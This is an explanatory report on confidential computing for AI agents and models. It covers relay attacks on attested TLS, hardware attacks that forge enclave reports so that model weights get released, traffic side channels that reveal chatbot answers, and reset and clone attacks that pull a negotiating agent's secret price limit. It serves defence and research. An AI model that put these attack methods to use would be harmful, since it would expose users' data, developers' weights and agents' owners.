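| The challenge, the public key and the early exporter | An earlier draft internet standard |

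The three researchers used ProVerif, a program that treats the cryptography as unbreakable and searches for attacks by an opponent who can intercept, alter and combine messages. They used it to check a condition that a secure binding must meet. If a client accepts a report on a connection with secret x, and the server issued the same report on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. They defined three levels of this condition, depending on which secret it covers: g^xy, the key that protects the client's handshake messages, or the key that protects the data the client sends afterwards. A design that meets the third level also meets the other two.

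*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven mechanisms, and that none reached even the first level. The early exporter does not help because an attacker who sees the opening message can also compute that exporter.

The flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-33697, covers only Cocos AI and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists the affected versions as 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Edgeless Systems and another company, Privasys, published their own advisories. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack, and had not used formal methods. In September, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues,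 2026) still described Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable.

How much this matters depends on the design. If a report is bound only to a challenge, an attacker can relay it without stealing a key. Cocos AI also includes the public key in the report. Miladinovic and colleagues say this protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the enclave, but concede that everything then depends on that assumption. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the flaw is in one way of joining attestation to a connection and does not compromise the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a rival design, but the papers support this claim.

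However, a host may be able to get the key without breaking the enclave. Sardar and colleagues point out that software inside the virtual machine usually generates the key, and that poor randomness can make it predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors returned insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. A virtual machine that restarts from a saved state may also generate the same key twice.

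### Repairing the protocol

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet proposed adding a cryptographic value to the message in which the server signs the handshake, which reaches the second level. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, announced that Cocos AI had moved to a design at that level. The proposal is unlikely to become the internet standard in this form because it changes a TLS message. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains TLS, and the charter of SEAT, its working group on attested connections, rules out such changes (*Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*).

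*Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) favours attesting after the handshake. Both sides can then derive a value from the secrets of the finished connection, and the enclave puts it in the report data. A host that relays messages has one connection with the client and another with the enclave, so the two values differ and the report fails the client's check, even if the host has stolen the key that signs handshakes. The client must send nothing confidential until it has checked the report. It can also ask for new reports later, which is useful for an AI agent that stays connected for days. Google and Microsoft attest after the handshake, and Privasys switched to this method in September 2026.

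Supporters of attestation during the handshake want to save a network round trip. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems found that setting up the connection and producing a report took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD and 1,020 on Intel, while connecting to a neighbouring machine took less than two. The saving is therefore trivial between nearby machines, but it grows when they are on different continents. Yaroslav Rosomakho, who co-chairs SEAT, objects that a delay after the connection opens may disrupt streaming services more than a slower start.

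*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes how to attest during the handshake without altering TLS or the application. A component inside the virtual machine, TLSLatch, puts a hash of the server's g^y in the report data, and the client compares it with a hash of the g^y it received. If the host substitutes its own value, the hashes differ. The client also has to trust TLSLatch to attest only values that belong to a live connection on its own machine.

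SEAT's charter commits the group to working with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the standard. That should catch flaws an ordinary review misses, but an analysis covers only the properties that researchers think to test. *Identity Crisis* also used ProVerif but did not find the later relay attack. And a proof about the protocol would not have revealed that Cocos AI's code accepted empty report data. The standard will take some time yet. According to the minutes in *SEAT Working Group meeting*, seven participants at a March 2026 meeting had read the latest draft for attestation during the handshake and 19 had not.

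### Proving where the machine stands

A verifier can ask for evidence of the machine's location if it is concerned that work is being diverted to a back room. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying the enclave's report to a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component that produces its own attestation of the server. The verifier then has to trust the data centre's operator as well as the chip maker.

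Google offers a simpler check for Intel TDX. Each platform has an identifier, which appears in the certificate that accompanies its reports. Anyone can look up the identifier in a registry that Google publishes to see whether the machine belongs to Google. Flashbots, a blockchain research company, has added this lookup to its verification software. The verifier has to trust Google to keep the registry accurate.

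Smaller hosting companies may have no such registry. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members include the enclave-based AI provider Phala, is building a shared one. zkVerify (2025), another member, reports that the alliance attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb in its first ceremony. A verifier who uses this registry trusts the alliance to have identified the machines correctly and the hosting companies to keep intruders away from them afterwards.

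*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that an organisation's endorsement of its machines can also defeat relay attacks, because nobody can physically extract a key from a well-guarded server. This assumes that keys leak only through physical attacks, but the faulty random numbers on Zen 5 suggest that they may leak in other ways. The defence also fails if the report is bound only to a challenge, because the host could then relay a report from a genuine machine in Google's server hall. The location check would succeed while the client's data went elsewhere.

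A proof of location requires little extra trust from the developer with the rented server, who already relies on the cloud provider to guard the building. It would also help the camera buyer avoid sending her agent to a server that no registry lists. It is much less useful to someone who wants to keep prompts from Google, because Google's staff can reach any machine shown to be in Google's data centre.

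## How enclaves have been broken

Researchers have stolen the keys that sign attestation reports and have made genuine processors sign false ones. Some attacks need only control of the host's software, while others need a few minutes with the server's case open. Still other attacks leave the enclave intact and infer secrets from timing, memory access patterns or message sizes.

In 2018, the Foreshadow attack on SGX showed that one stolen key could undermine trust in reports from other machines. Defuse.ca's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023) explains that a processor sometimes runs instructions early and then has to cancel them, which can leave traces of secret data in its cache. Foreshadow used these traces to extract the secrets of Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs reports. Because Intel's scheme at the time kept signers anonymous, a verifier could not tell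 a report forged with a stolen key from one signed by an uncompromised machine. Intel has since fixed the flaw.

### Misrouting the security processor's messages

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by a network called the Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the processor cores, memory and devices. It also carries messages for the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small co-processor that sets up SEV-SNP and signs its reports. The PSP's protections depend on those messages reaching the right place. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* points out that the hypervisor and the BIOS (the software that starts the server) can both change the network's settings, even though SEV-SNP treats them as hostile.

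In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) attacked the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each memory page and which the PSP fills in when SEV-SNP starts. A malicious BIOS cannot change the locked routing rules for memory, but it can change the rules for devices, which the network checks first. The researchers made the table's addresses look like those of a device, so the PSP's writes never reached the table. The hypervisor could then forge attestation reports and switch on a confidential virtual machine's debug mode, which gave it access to the machine's memory.

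The attack in *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) requires control of only the hypervisor. The hypervisor isn't permitted to change the most sensitive control registers, so the attack uses the PSP, which is. The hypervisor places a device's registers at an address that normally belongs to memory, then has the PSP do a routine job there that writes the attacker's values into the registers. The researchers used this to switch off the check that keeps devices out of a virtual machine's memory. The attack worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5, AMD's two latest generations at the time, and took 1 to 25 milliseconds.

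*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the PSP use out-of-date memory. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, so the copy in main memory can be old. The hardware normally checks the caches before it answers a read, but the hypervisor could turn off this check for the PSP by changing a register. The PSP then read old data, and a core could later overwrite what the PSP had written. This let the hypervisor forge the record that holds a virtual machine's measurement and debug setting. The attack also succeeded every time on the Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors tested.

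The most recent of these attacks, *Mior* (2026), again stops the PSP from filling in the Reverse Map Table. The attacker redirects the PSP's reads and writes to a device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers believe that the PSP reads its values back to check them, and the card can return them correctly. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table remains blank.

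The debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the researchers copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one. The AI developer's key server would accept such a machine and send it the key to the weights. The researchers ran the attack on one Zen 5 processor with a modified BIOS. They did not test Zen 3 or Zen 4 but consider both potentially affected.

All four attacks came from ETH Zurich, where researchers had already found a related weakness. *RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that a single write to the Reverse Map Table could defeat SEV-SNP on Zen 3, 4 and 5. Schlüter and his co-authors considered both companies' designs, but found Intel's checks too poorly documented to analyse and turned to AMD, which had published more of its code. The attacks' focus on AMD is therefore not good evidence that Intel's network is safer.

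### Reading what the processor leaves behind

SKYFALL, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026, exploits a shortcut in AMD's caches. A piece of data may be in any of several cache slots. To save time, the processor predicts the slot from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address, and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can share a micro-tag, so the processor may use someone else's data until the full check catches the mistake. An attacker can then infer that data from small differences in timing.

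AMD had issued defences against an earlier version of this attack. *SKYFALL* reports that those defences were incomplete because the processor also computes micro-tags for physical and internal addresses. An attacker can choose an ordinary address whose micro-tag matches that of protected data.

The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has already cached part of the machine's saved state, and the processor does not clean up as usual. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had modified the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. According to The Hacker News, they think a real attacker could instead advance the machine in small steps until the key appeared. They also extracted decrypted microcode, the processor's internal instructions, which AMD keeps secret.

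A hypervisor can also do damage without reading anything. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported on StackWarp, an attack in which researchers at the German security institute CISPA used an undocumented control bit to interfere with the part of AMD processors that speeds up a program's stack operations. The stack holds data including the addresses a program returns to after finishing a task.

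### Tapping the memory wires

Physical attacks exploit the two weaknesses of AES-XTS memory encryption. Writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext, and old ciphertexts still decrypt correctly. To do this, an attacker puts an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

WireTap, published in 2025, uses an interposer to listen to servers with DDR4 memory. Its main target was the key with which SGX signs reports. To sign a report with hash *h*, the quoting enclave picks a secret random number *k*, computes a value *r* from it, and then computes

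*s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k* (mod *n*)

Here *d* is the private key and *n* is a fixed public number. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which everyone can see. Anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange the formula and calculate the private key:

*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r* (mod *n*)

The quoting enclave handles *k* in small pieces, each with only a few possible values. Equal values give equal ciphertexts, so the researchers could recognise the pieces on the memory wires and work out *k* after observing just one signature, without breaking the encryption.

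Battering RAM, from the same year, tampers with DDR4 memory traffic instead of only observing it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts and checks its memory. It then makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so that the attacker can capture a victim's ciphertext and write it back later or at a different address. SGX on these servers used one memory encryption key for all enclaves, so the attacker's own enclave could decrypt data captured from another. On AMD's processors, the attack could restore an old measurement and make an altered virtual machine pass attestation.

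Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to tap. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tapped it in TEE.fail by slowing the memory down until second-hand laboratory equipment could keep up. They extracted Intel's signing key and forged reports for both SGX and TDX. AMD's signing key never passes over the memory wires, because the PSP signs reports inside the chip. On AMD servers, they instead took a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine. AMD's optional ciphertext hiding did not prevent this, because it stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but not someone who has tapped the wires.

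TEE.fail also defeated the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs without breaking into a GPU. The AI developer's key server checks two reports, one from the GPU and one from the processor. The GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, but only the processor's report shows that the software controlling the GPU runs in an enclave. A host with a stolen Intel key can forge the processor's report for an ordinary virtual machine and send it with a genuine GPU report. The server then releases the key to the model's weights, and the host reads the weights from the virtual machine's memory. The GPU's report also wasn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the host could use one from a GPU elsewhere and run the model with no protection at all.

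The table compares the attacks by the access they need. The equipment prices leave out the server and the researchers' labour.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Platform | Extra equipment | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | AMD SEV-SNP | None | AMD issued a fix |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | None | AMD accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
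| Staleus | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | None | AMD accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device | AMD SEV-SNP | A device such as a graphics card | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
| SKYFALL | Hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | None | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| WireTap | System software and memory slots | Intel SGX with DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope |
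| Battering RAM | System software and memory slots | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | System software and memory slots | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD consider it out of scope |

### The dispute over physical attacks

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer for the technique behind Battering RAM.

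In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Cloud companies sell enclaves as protection from the cloud company itself, which owns the building and employs the people who open the servers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes DDR5 servers reuse old memory, and lists several ways to get the physical access it requires. A technician or contractor could install the attack's interposer, someone could add it while the server is in transit, or a government could compel the provider to cooperate.

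The manufacturers are right that they have to exclude some attacks from what enclaves protect against. A processor must hold data unencrypted while it computes, so defuse.ca argues that no enclave can keep out a sufficiently well-equipped attacker who has the chip. But taking a chip apart in a laboratory is much harder than plugging in a $50 board. The Confidential Computing Consortium had counted monitoring the memory wires among the basic attacks that enclaves should resist. Anyone who wants a valuable model's weights can afford attacks at these prices.

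The history of SGX also supports the critics. Unmitigated Risk traces SGX to copy protection on desktop computers, where the adversary is often the person who owns the machine and can open it. Intel weakened SGX against physical attacks by dropping the integrity tree, while the industry was beginning to advertise SGX as protection from the operator.

A well-guarded building does not protect a developer from signing keys stolen elsewhere. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and forge reports that fool any verifier that accepts every genuine Intel machine, which is why the registries of known machines matter.

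### Leaks from an intact enclave

A host can learn a lot without breaking an enclave, because it assigns the virtual machine's memory, shares caches with it and carries its network traffic. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that tracks an Intel TDX virtual machine's memory accesses by page (typically 4,096 bytes) and by cache line (64 bytes). The tool reveals which parts of memory the program uses, but not their contents.

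An attacker can sometimes learn a secret just from where a program accesses memory. In one attack on AMD's confidential virtual machines, researchers watched a single use of a 4,096-bit RSA key and correctly recovered 99.7 per cent of its bits, even though they could distinguish memory accesses only to within 256 bytes. The encryption program accessed different parts of its memory depending on the key, so the pattern of accesses revealed the key.

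Language models have a similar weakness when they run on the processor. A model looks up each token of the prompt in a table. In Llama2 7B, each of the 32,000 tokens has an entry of 8,192 bytes, the size of two memory pages, so a host that sees which pages the model reads could, in principle, reconstruct the prompt. A GPU would do this lookup in its own protected memory, but the processor still converts the user's text into tokens, and the pattern of memory accesses in that step can also reveal information about the text.

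AMD considers these leaks outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and AMD's *SNPeek* advises programmers to write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Cryptographers have written small routines this way for years. This is harder to do in the software around a language model, which processes text of different lengths and uses lookup tables for speed.

The size of encrypted messages is easier to observe, because even an eavesdropper on the network can see it. A chatbot usually sends its answer one token, or a few characters, at a time as the model generates it. Encryption hides the characters but barely changes the length of each message, so the message sizes reveal the length of each token. In 2024, researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained a language model to guess the text from these lengths. They reconstructed 29 per cent of the answers accurately and identified the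 topic of 55 per cent.

Grouping several tokens into one message makes this harder, but timing and total size still reveal information. In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested an attack called Whisper Leak on 28 language models. They trained classifiers to recognise encrypted conversations about a sensitive topic such as money laundering. The classifiers often scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines how many target conversations they find with how many of their alarms are correct. In a scenario where only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, the researchers could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations without a false alarm for many models.

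These experiments used ordinary services, but an enclave would not prevent the attacks, because it would send out the same encrypted messages. The host can also observe more than a network eavesdropper, since it can time the transfers between the processor and the GPU. The Microsoft researchers tried random padding, grouping tokens and adding decoy messages, each of which reduced the leak without stopping it. A service could hide more by sending the complete answer at once, padded to a fixed length, but the user would have to wait longer for the first word.

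### What updates can repair

AMD can fix many of the flaws that software attacks exploit by locking a setting or adding a missing check in a firmware or microcode update. The owner cannot install these updates on a rented server, so she depends on the host, but she can check the firmware version in the attestation report. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from that version, which prevents a host with old firmware from claiming to run the new one.

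A strict verifier can still reject honest hosts that are waiting for an update. AMD's firmware for Mior was dated August 2026, but the company planned to send the platform firmware to server makers only in December, and they then have to pass it on to customers. If the developer's key server requires the update at once, it may reject every available machine.

Owners are also exposed for a time without knowing it. Giersfeld and his co-authors report in *BreakFAST* (2026) that they told AMD of their findings on 26 September 2025 and agreed to publish on 12 May 2026, more than seven months later. In 2023, defuse.ca advised developers to assume that SGX could remain vulnerable to a known flaw for six to 12 months. Its author would not place much trust in any enclave until flaws that break attestation were as rare as one every three years. SEV-SNP had four such flaws in 2026 from the Infinity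 Fabric attacks alone.

More such flaws are likely. Giersfeld and colleagues describe their specific fixes for BreakFAST as a stopgap, and Mior exploited a different flaw from Fabricked, so the earlier repair did not cover it. The Infinity Fabric's settings are spread over dozens of components and have too many combinations to test exhaustively. The researchers behind the series therefore want manufacturers to redesign these networks to withstand hostile hosts, which would require new chips.

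Stopping the attacks on memory encryption also requires new chips. The memory controller encrypts data in fixed circuits, and an update cannot make it produce a different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data or keep version numbers for a terabyte of memory. Intel recommended its memory encryption mode that stores integrity values, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as added protection against Battering RAM. This mode does not stop TEE.fail, which extracts keys by observing memory traffic without altering the data.

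Programmers can protect some secrets on existing hardware by mixing them with fresh random numbers before writing them to memory, so that equal values no longer look equal. This is practical for a routine that signs reports but not for an entire operating system. Intel can also revoke a stolen signing key, but only if someone discovers the theft.

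## Resetting, rolling back and copying a sealed agent

Even if an enclave leaked nothing, the host would still decide when a program starts and stops, how many copies of it run, and which saved data each copy gets back. The host can extract secrets using these powers alone. The camera seller can reset the buyer's agent to its initial state, with no record of earlier runs. He can also roll it back to an earlier saved state, or clone it into several copies that run at once with no contact between them.

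### Finding the limit by resetting the agent

Suppose the agent's secret maximum is a whole number of euros from 0 to 1,023, and the agent answers each offer with yes or no. The buyer expects sellers to probe for the limit, so she has it leave after three offers. Three answers could narrow the limit only to a range of 128 values.

The seller gets round this by making one offer, noting the answer and resetting the agent, so that its count of offers goes back to zero. He always offers the price in the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, and since 1,024 is 2^10, ten offers leave a single value. If the limit is €500, the search runs as follows:

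| Run | Offer | Answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €512 | No | 0–511 |
| 2 | €256 | Yes | 256–511 |
| 3 | €384 | Yes | 384–511 |
| 4 | €448 | Yes | 448–511 |
| 5 | €480 | Yes | 480–511 |
| 6 | €496 | Yes | 496–511 |
| 7 | €504 | No | 496–503 |
| 8 | €500 | Yes | 500–503 |
| 9 | €502 | No | 500–501 |
| 10 | €501 | No | 500 |

The agent signs an order each time it accepts a price, so the seller now has six orders, one of them for €500. He sends that one to the bank and deletes the rest. If the bank pays only one order per agent, the buyer won't be charged for six cameras, but she will still pay her maximum. The seller has not read the enclave's memory, and an attestation report from any of the ten runs would be valid.

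Resets also work against an agent whose behaviour is partly random, as a language model's usually is. Suppose the agent normally bargains when it hears €490, but accepts at once in 5 per cent of runs. The seller repeats the conversation until he gets the run he wants. The chance of at least one such concession in *n* independent runs is

1 − 0.95^*n*

If each run has a 5 per cent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 64 per cent for 20 runs and about 95 per cent for 60. The buyer may have tested her agent and found a 5 per cent failure rate acceptable, but that rate applies to a seller who gets only one conversation. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes the same attack with clones, in which the host launches many copies of a randomised program and keeps the output it prefers.

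### Deriving randomness from the input

The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali worked out a partial cure in 2000, called resettable zero-knowledge. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A smart card, for example, can prove that it holds a secret number *x* without disclosing it. In one classic scheme the card picks a random number *k* and sends a value computed from it. The card reader replies with a challenge *c*, and the card answers

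*s* = *k* + *c*·*x* (mod *q*)

where *q* is a fixed public number. One answer gives away nothing about *x*, because the random *k* hides it. But a thief who can reset the card to the same *k* can send a second challenge *c*′ and get a second answer *s*′. Subtracting one answer from the other removes *k*:

*x* = (*s* − *s*′) / (*c* − *c*′) (mod *q*)

In outline, the fix is to make the reader commit to its challenge first, by sending a scrambled version of the challenge that prevents it from switching to another one later. The card then computes *k* by applying a secret function to that commitment. If the thief resets the card and repeats the commitment, the card uses the same *k*, but he has to use the same challenge, so he gets the same answer. If he sends a different commitment, the card uses an unrelated *k*, so he again gains nothing from the reset.

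The buyer can apply this idea by having her agent use a secret function to derive its random choices from the conversation so far. If the seller then repeats the €490 conversation word for word 60 times, he gets the same reply each time. Clones with the same secret function also give that reply.

However, the seller can change the wording. "€490", "€490.00" and "490 euros, final offer" are different inputs, so each gives him a new random draw. If each draw still has a 5 per cent chance of a concession, 60 rewordings bring his chance of getting at least one back to about 95 per cent. He can also do better than chance by keeping the phrases that work and building on them, since the agent has no record of his earlier attempts. Making the model always choose its most probable next word has the same weakness, because a small change in the input can change the answer.

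The buyer could have the agent accept only a price in whole euros, with no other text. That would stop the rewording but remove most of the reason for using a language model. The seller could still run the binary search, because the agent has to answer €496 and €504 differently. Unlike the smart card's honest answers, which reveal nothing about *x*, the agent's honest answers reveal something about the limit, so the buyer has to restrict how many the seller gets. One-time programs and quantum tokens are meant to make a second run impossible, but it is more common to give the agent a record that survives a restart.

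### Why one machine cannot recognise its latest state

The agent could write each offer to disk before answering, but the seller controls the disk. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *ROLLBACCINE*, distinguish swapping in old data while the agent is running from doing so after a crash. The agent can detect a swap while it is running by keeping a hash of the latest data in its protected memory. A crash erases that hash, so the seller crashes the agent before restoring the old disk.

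The restarted agent has only its program, the keys it can derive or request, and the data the host supplies. If the seller restores the disk as it stood after the first offer, the agent receives exactly what it would have received after a power failure at that point. No program can therefore accept the data in one case and reject it in the other.

Chu and colleagues give the example of a program that blocks an account after ten password attempts and keeps the count on disk. An attacker makes some guesses, crashes the program, restores the old count and continues. At ten guesses a round, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take 1,000 rounds. In *Nimble*, Angel, Basu and colleagues describe a real service that faces this threat, the messaging app Signal, which lets users back up secret keys under a short PIN and uses an enclave to limit wrong guesses. They add that a host could erase the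 record of a payment, or return a virtual machine to an older operating system with a known flaw.

### Keeping the latest version number elsewhere

The agent needs some record that the host cannot restore to an earlier value. One candidate is a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power fails. Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, explain how an enclave uses one. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and encrypts the new value with the state. After a restart, it compares the value in the saved state with the counter. If the host supplies state 7 when the counter is at 8, the enclave stops.

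A crash at the wrong moment can look like an attack. If the power fails after the counter reaches 8 but before state 8 is saved to disk, the enclave will report a rollback even though the host is honest. Some schemes recover by rerunning the interrupted step, but the step must then give the same result as before. An agent that makes random choices can do this only if it can reproduce those choices, for example by deriving them from its input.

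Counters are also slow and tied to one machine. Brandenburger and colleagues report that an increment often takes several milliseconds, because the security chips that hold the counters limit the rate to keep them from running out. If each save needs a five-millisecond increment, a server can save its state at most 200 times a second. A cloud provider cannot move the program to another server without help from a trusted party, because the counter stays on the original machine. Briongos, Karame and colleagues note in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) that SGX programs in the cloud have no hardware counters.

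Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) proposed in *ROTE* that several machines keep the record for one another, and found this significantly faster than using non-volatile memory on one machine. The host can break the scheme only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. This gives the buyer little protection if the camera seller owns all the machines, so the buyer would want some that belong to other people.

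Lightweight Collective Memory, a system built by Brandenburger and colleagues, relies on a service's users instead. Each user's software keeps a small, fixed-size record of what it has seen and checks that the enclave's replies fit it. The host can still show two users different histories, but it can then never show one user the other's later operations, because the mismatch would expose the attack. The system also tells users when a majority of them have seen an operation, after which the host can no longer drop it undetected. A key-value store (a simple database) with this protection ran at 72 to 98 per cent of the speed of the same store in SGX alone.

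The design requires all users to be honest and trust one another. It suits a shared database better than it suits the camera buyer, who is offline while her agent bargains and has no other users to compare records with. Her bank could serve as a second user, but it would learn of an attack only when it next heard from the agent.

### Nimble and Rollbaccine

Angel and colleagues designed Nimble as a service that a cloud provider runs for its customers. It stores data in a ledger, a list that programs can only add to. Small programs called endorsers run in enclaves on several machines and keep the ledger's latest entry in protected memory. The endorsers have no command for returning to an earlier entry.

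To save a new state, an application signs the state, the ledger's name and the new version number together, then adds the signed entry to the ledger. To read the state back, the application sends a fresh random number, and the endorsers sign that number along with the latest entry. The application checks that enough endorsers have signed and that the entry's version number matches its position in the ledger. The random number prevents the provider from reusing old signatures, much as the challenge does in remote attestation.

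Nimble also handles a crash that happens after an application saves its state but before it updates the ledger. The application can keep its full state in ordinary storage and only a hash of it in the ledger. It writes to storage first, so storage is never more than one version ahead of the ledger. If storage is ahead after a restart, the application checks its own signature on the stored state and finishes the interrupted update.

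The customer has to trust the processor makers and the endorser code, but not the rest of the provider's software. The endorser code is short, and Angel and colleagues proved the core protocol safe with a program verifier. Nimble handled 50,000 requests a second with storage in memory, with a delay of under three milliseconds. It handled about 3,000 writes a second with Microsoft's Azure storage spread over several regions, and each write took 30 milliseconds.

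Programmers must change an application to use Nimble. To protect unmodified software, Chu and colleagues placed Rollbaccine between the file system and the disk. It copies disk writes to backup machines and restores lost data from those machines after an attack. Databases already mark the few writes that must survive a crash, so Rollbaccine waits only for those writes to be backed up and copies the others in the background.

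Rollbaccine's overhead was at most 19 per cent in most tests, including those of a widely used database and a distributed file system. It was much higher in a mail-server test that constantly forces data to disk, at 71 per cent for throughput and 2.7 times for delay. Rollbaccine outperformed Nimble by a factor of 208 on write-heavy work, although Rollbaccine's own developers made that comparison.

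| Defence | Where the latest version is on record | What the owner must trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic counter | A chip in the same machine | The chip and its connection to the enclave | Often several milliseconds per update |
| ROTE | Enclaves on several machines | The enclaves, and that the host cannot reset every machine | Lower than with non-volatile memory on one machine |
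| Lightweight Collective Memory | The users' own devices | The enclave and all the users | 2–28% of throughput |
| Nimble | Endorsers in several enclaves | The processors and the endorser code | 3 milliseconds with storage in memory, 30 for writes to Azure across regions |
| Rollbaccine | Backup machines | The enclaves, and that at least one machine still has the data | Up to 19% in most tests, 71% of throughput in the worst |

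This overhead matters more to a busy database than to a bargaining agent, because a 30-millisecond pause is trivial for a language model that takes seconds to write an answer. The agent has to record each offer before answering it, in a ledger that the buyer set up under a fixed name. If every new run could start its own ledger, a reset agent would find an empty one. The seller can also cut the connection to the ledger, in which case the agent must not answer.

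None of these systems corrects mistakes in the agent's own code. In the password program, one instruction forces the new count onto the disk before the program checks the guess. Chu and colleagues point out that without this instruction, an attacker could crash the program before the count reached the disk. The attacker would get unlimited guesses without rolling anything back, and Rollbaccine would preserve the wrong count.

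### Running copies at the same time

A counter that detects old state doesn't detect a second copy of the program. If the seller starts two agents from the latest saved state, both read the correct counter value. He can then give them different offers and record how each responds.

Cloning makes the search for the buyer's price limit faster. With 31 copies, the seller offers €32 to the first, €64 to the second and so on up to €992. The answers narrow the price limit to a range of 32 values. Another 31 copies, each given a different offer inside that range, reveal the exact number. Each copy hears only one offer, and the buyer allows three.

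Briongos and colleagues distinguish copying a running program, including its memory, from starting a second instance with the same code and saved data. SGX prevents the first, because the processor blocks any attempt to assign one enclave's memory page to another. It does not prevent the second on the same machine, where two instances of one program have the same identity and so get the same sealing key. If the owner gives one instance a secret and it saves the secret to disk, the other can read it. Intel acknowledges that SGX offers no way to tell the two instances apart.

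In a study of 72 published SGX applications, 14 were vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 used a monotonic counter to block rollback, and the other 11 used no protection against either attack. Seven of the 14 never saved their state, so they could not be rolled back but could still be cloned.

The 14 fall into three groups. Five are in-memory databases, where a host can connect users to different copies so that one user never sees another's changes. Seven save their state to disk, which lets the host produce several valid states and choose one at the next restart. The other two hide each user's requests among those of many others. If the host spreads users over several copies, each user's requests are hidden among fewer others.

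Databases did worst, with nine of 14 vulnerable, while none of the seven machine-learning applications were vulnerable. This is only mildly reassuring for AI agents, because an application that runs a fixed model on one input at a time has no history to split, whereas an agent that records offers and payments is closer to a database. The study also relied largely on design papers, and 55 of the 148 projects in the categories it considered lacked adequate documentation.

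The same research group built CloneBuster, which detects copies running on the same machine. Copies of a program use the same small part of the processor's cache and push out each other's data, which each copy detects as slower memory access. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, even with a demanding program running alongside. It adds about 800 lines of code that the owner must trust. A blockchain design called Proof of Luck more crudely reserves every monotonic counter on the machine at startup. This prevents a clone from starting, but it also prevents any other program from using a counter.

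The owner of a confidential virtual machine can also control cloning through their key server. Each new copy has to request the key to the disk or the weights, so the server can count the requests and refuse a second one. This works only if the server can distinguish a clone from a legitimate restart.

### Blockchains as shared memory

A blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain, using a protocol to agree on the order of the entries. No single host can remove an entry, so a blockchain could in principle serve as the memory that one machine lacks. Wilde and colleagues analysed 29 designs that combine blockchains with enclaves and found four ways of preventing conflicting histories.

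Some designs use enclaves that keep no changing state. A host cannot roll these back but can still clone them, and they cannot run programs that need to keep state. Others give each enclave a new random identity when it starts, which distinguishes clones but makes it harder to replace machines. A third group, which includes Lightweight Collective Memory, relies on a fixed set of users to watch for conflicts. The rest record every state change on the blockchain, so the program can run no faster than the chain.

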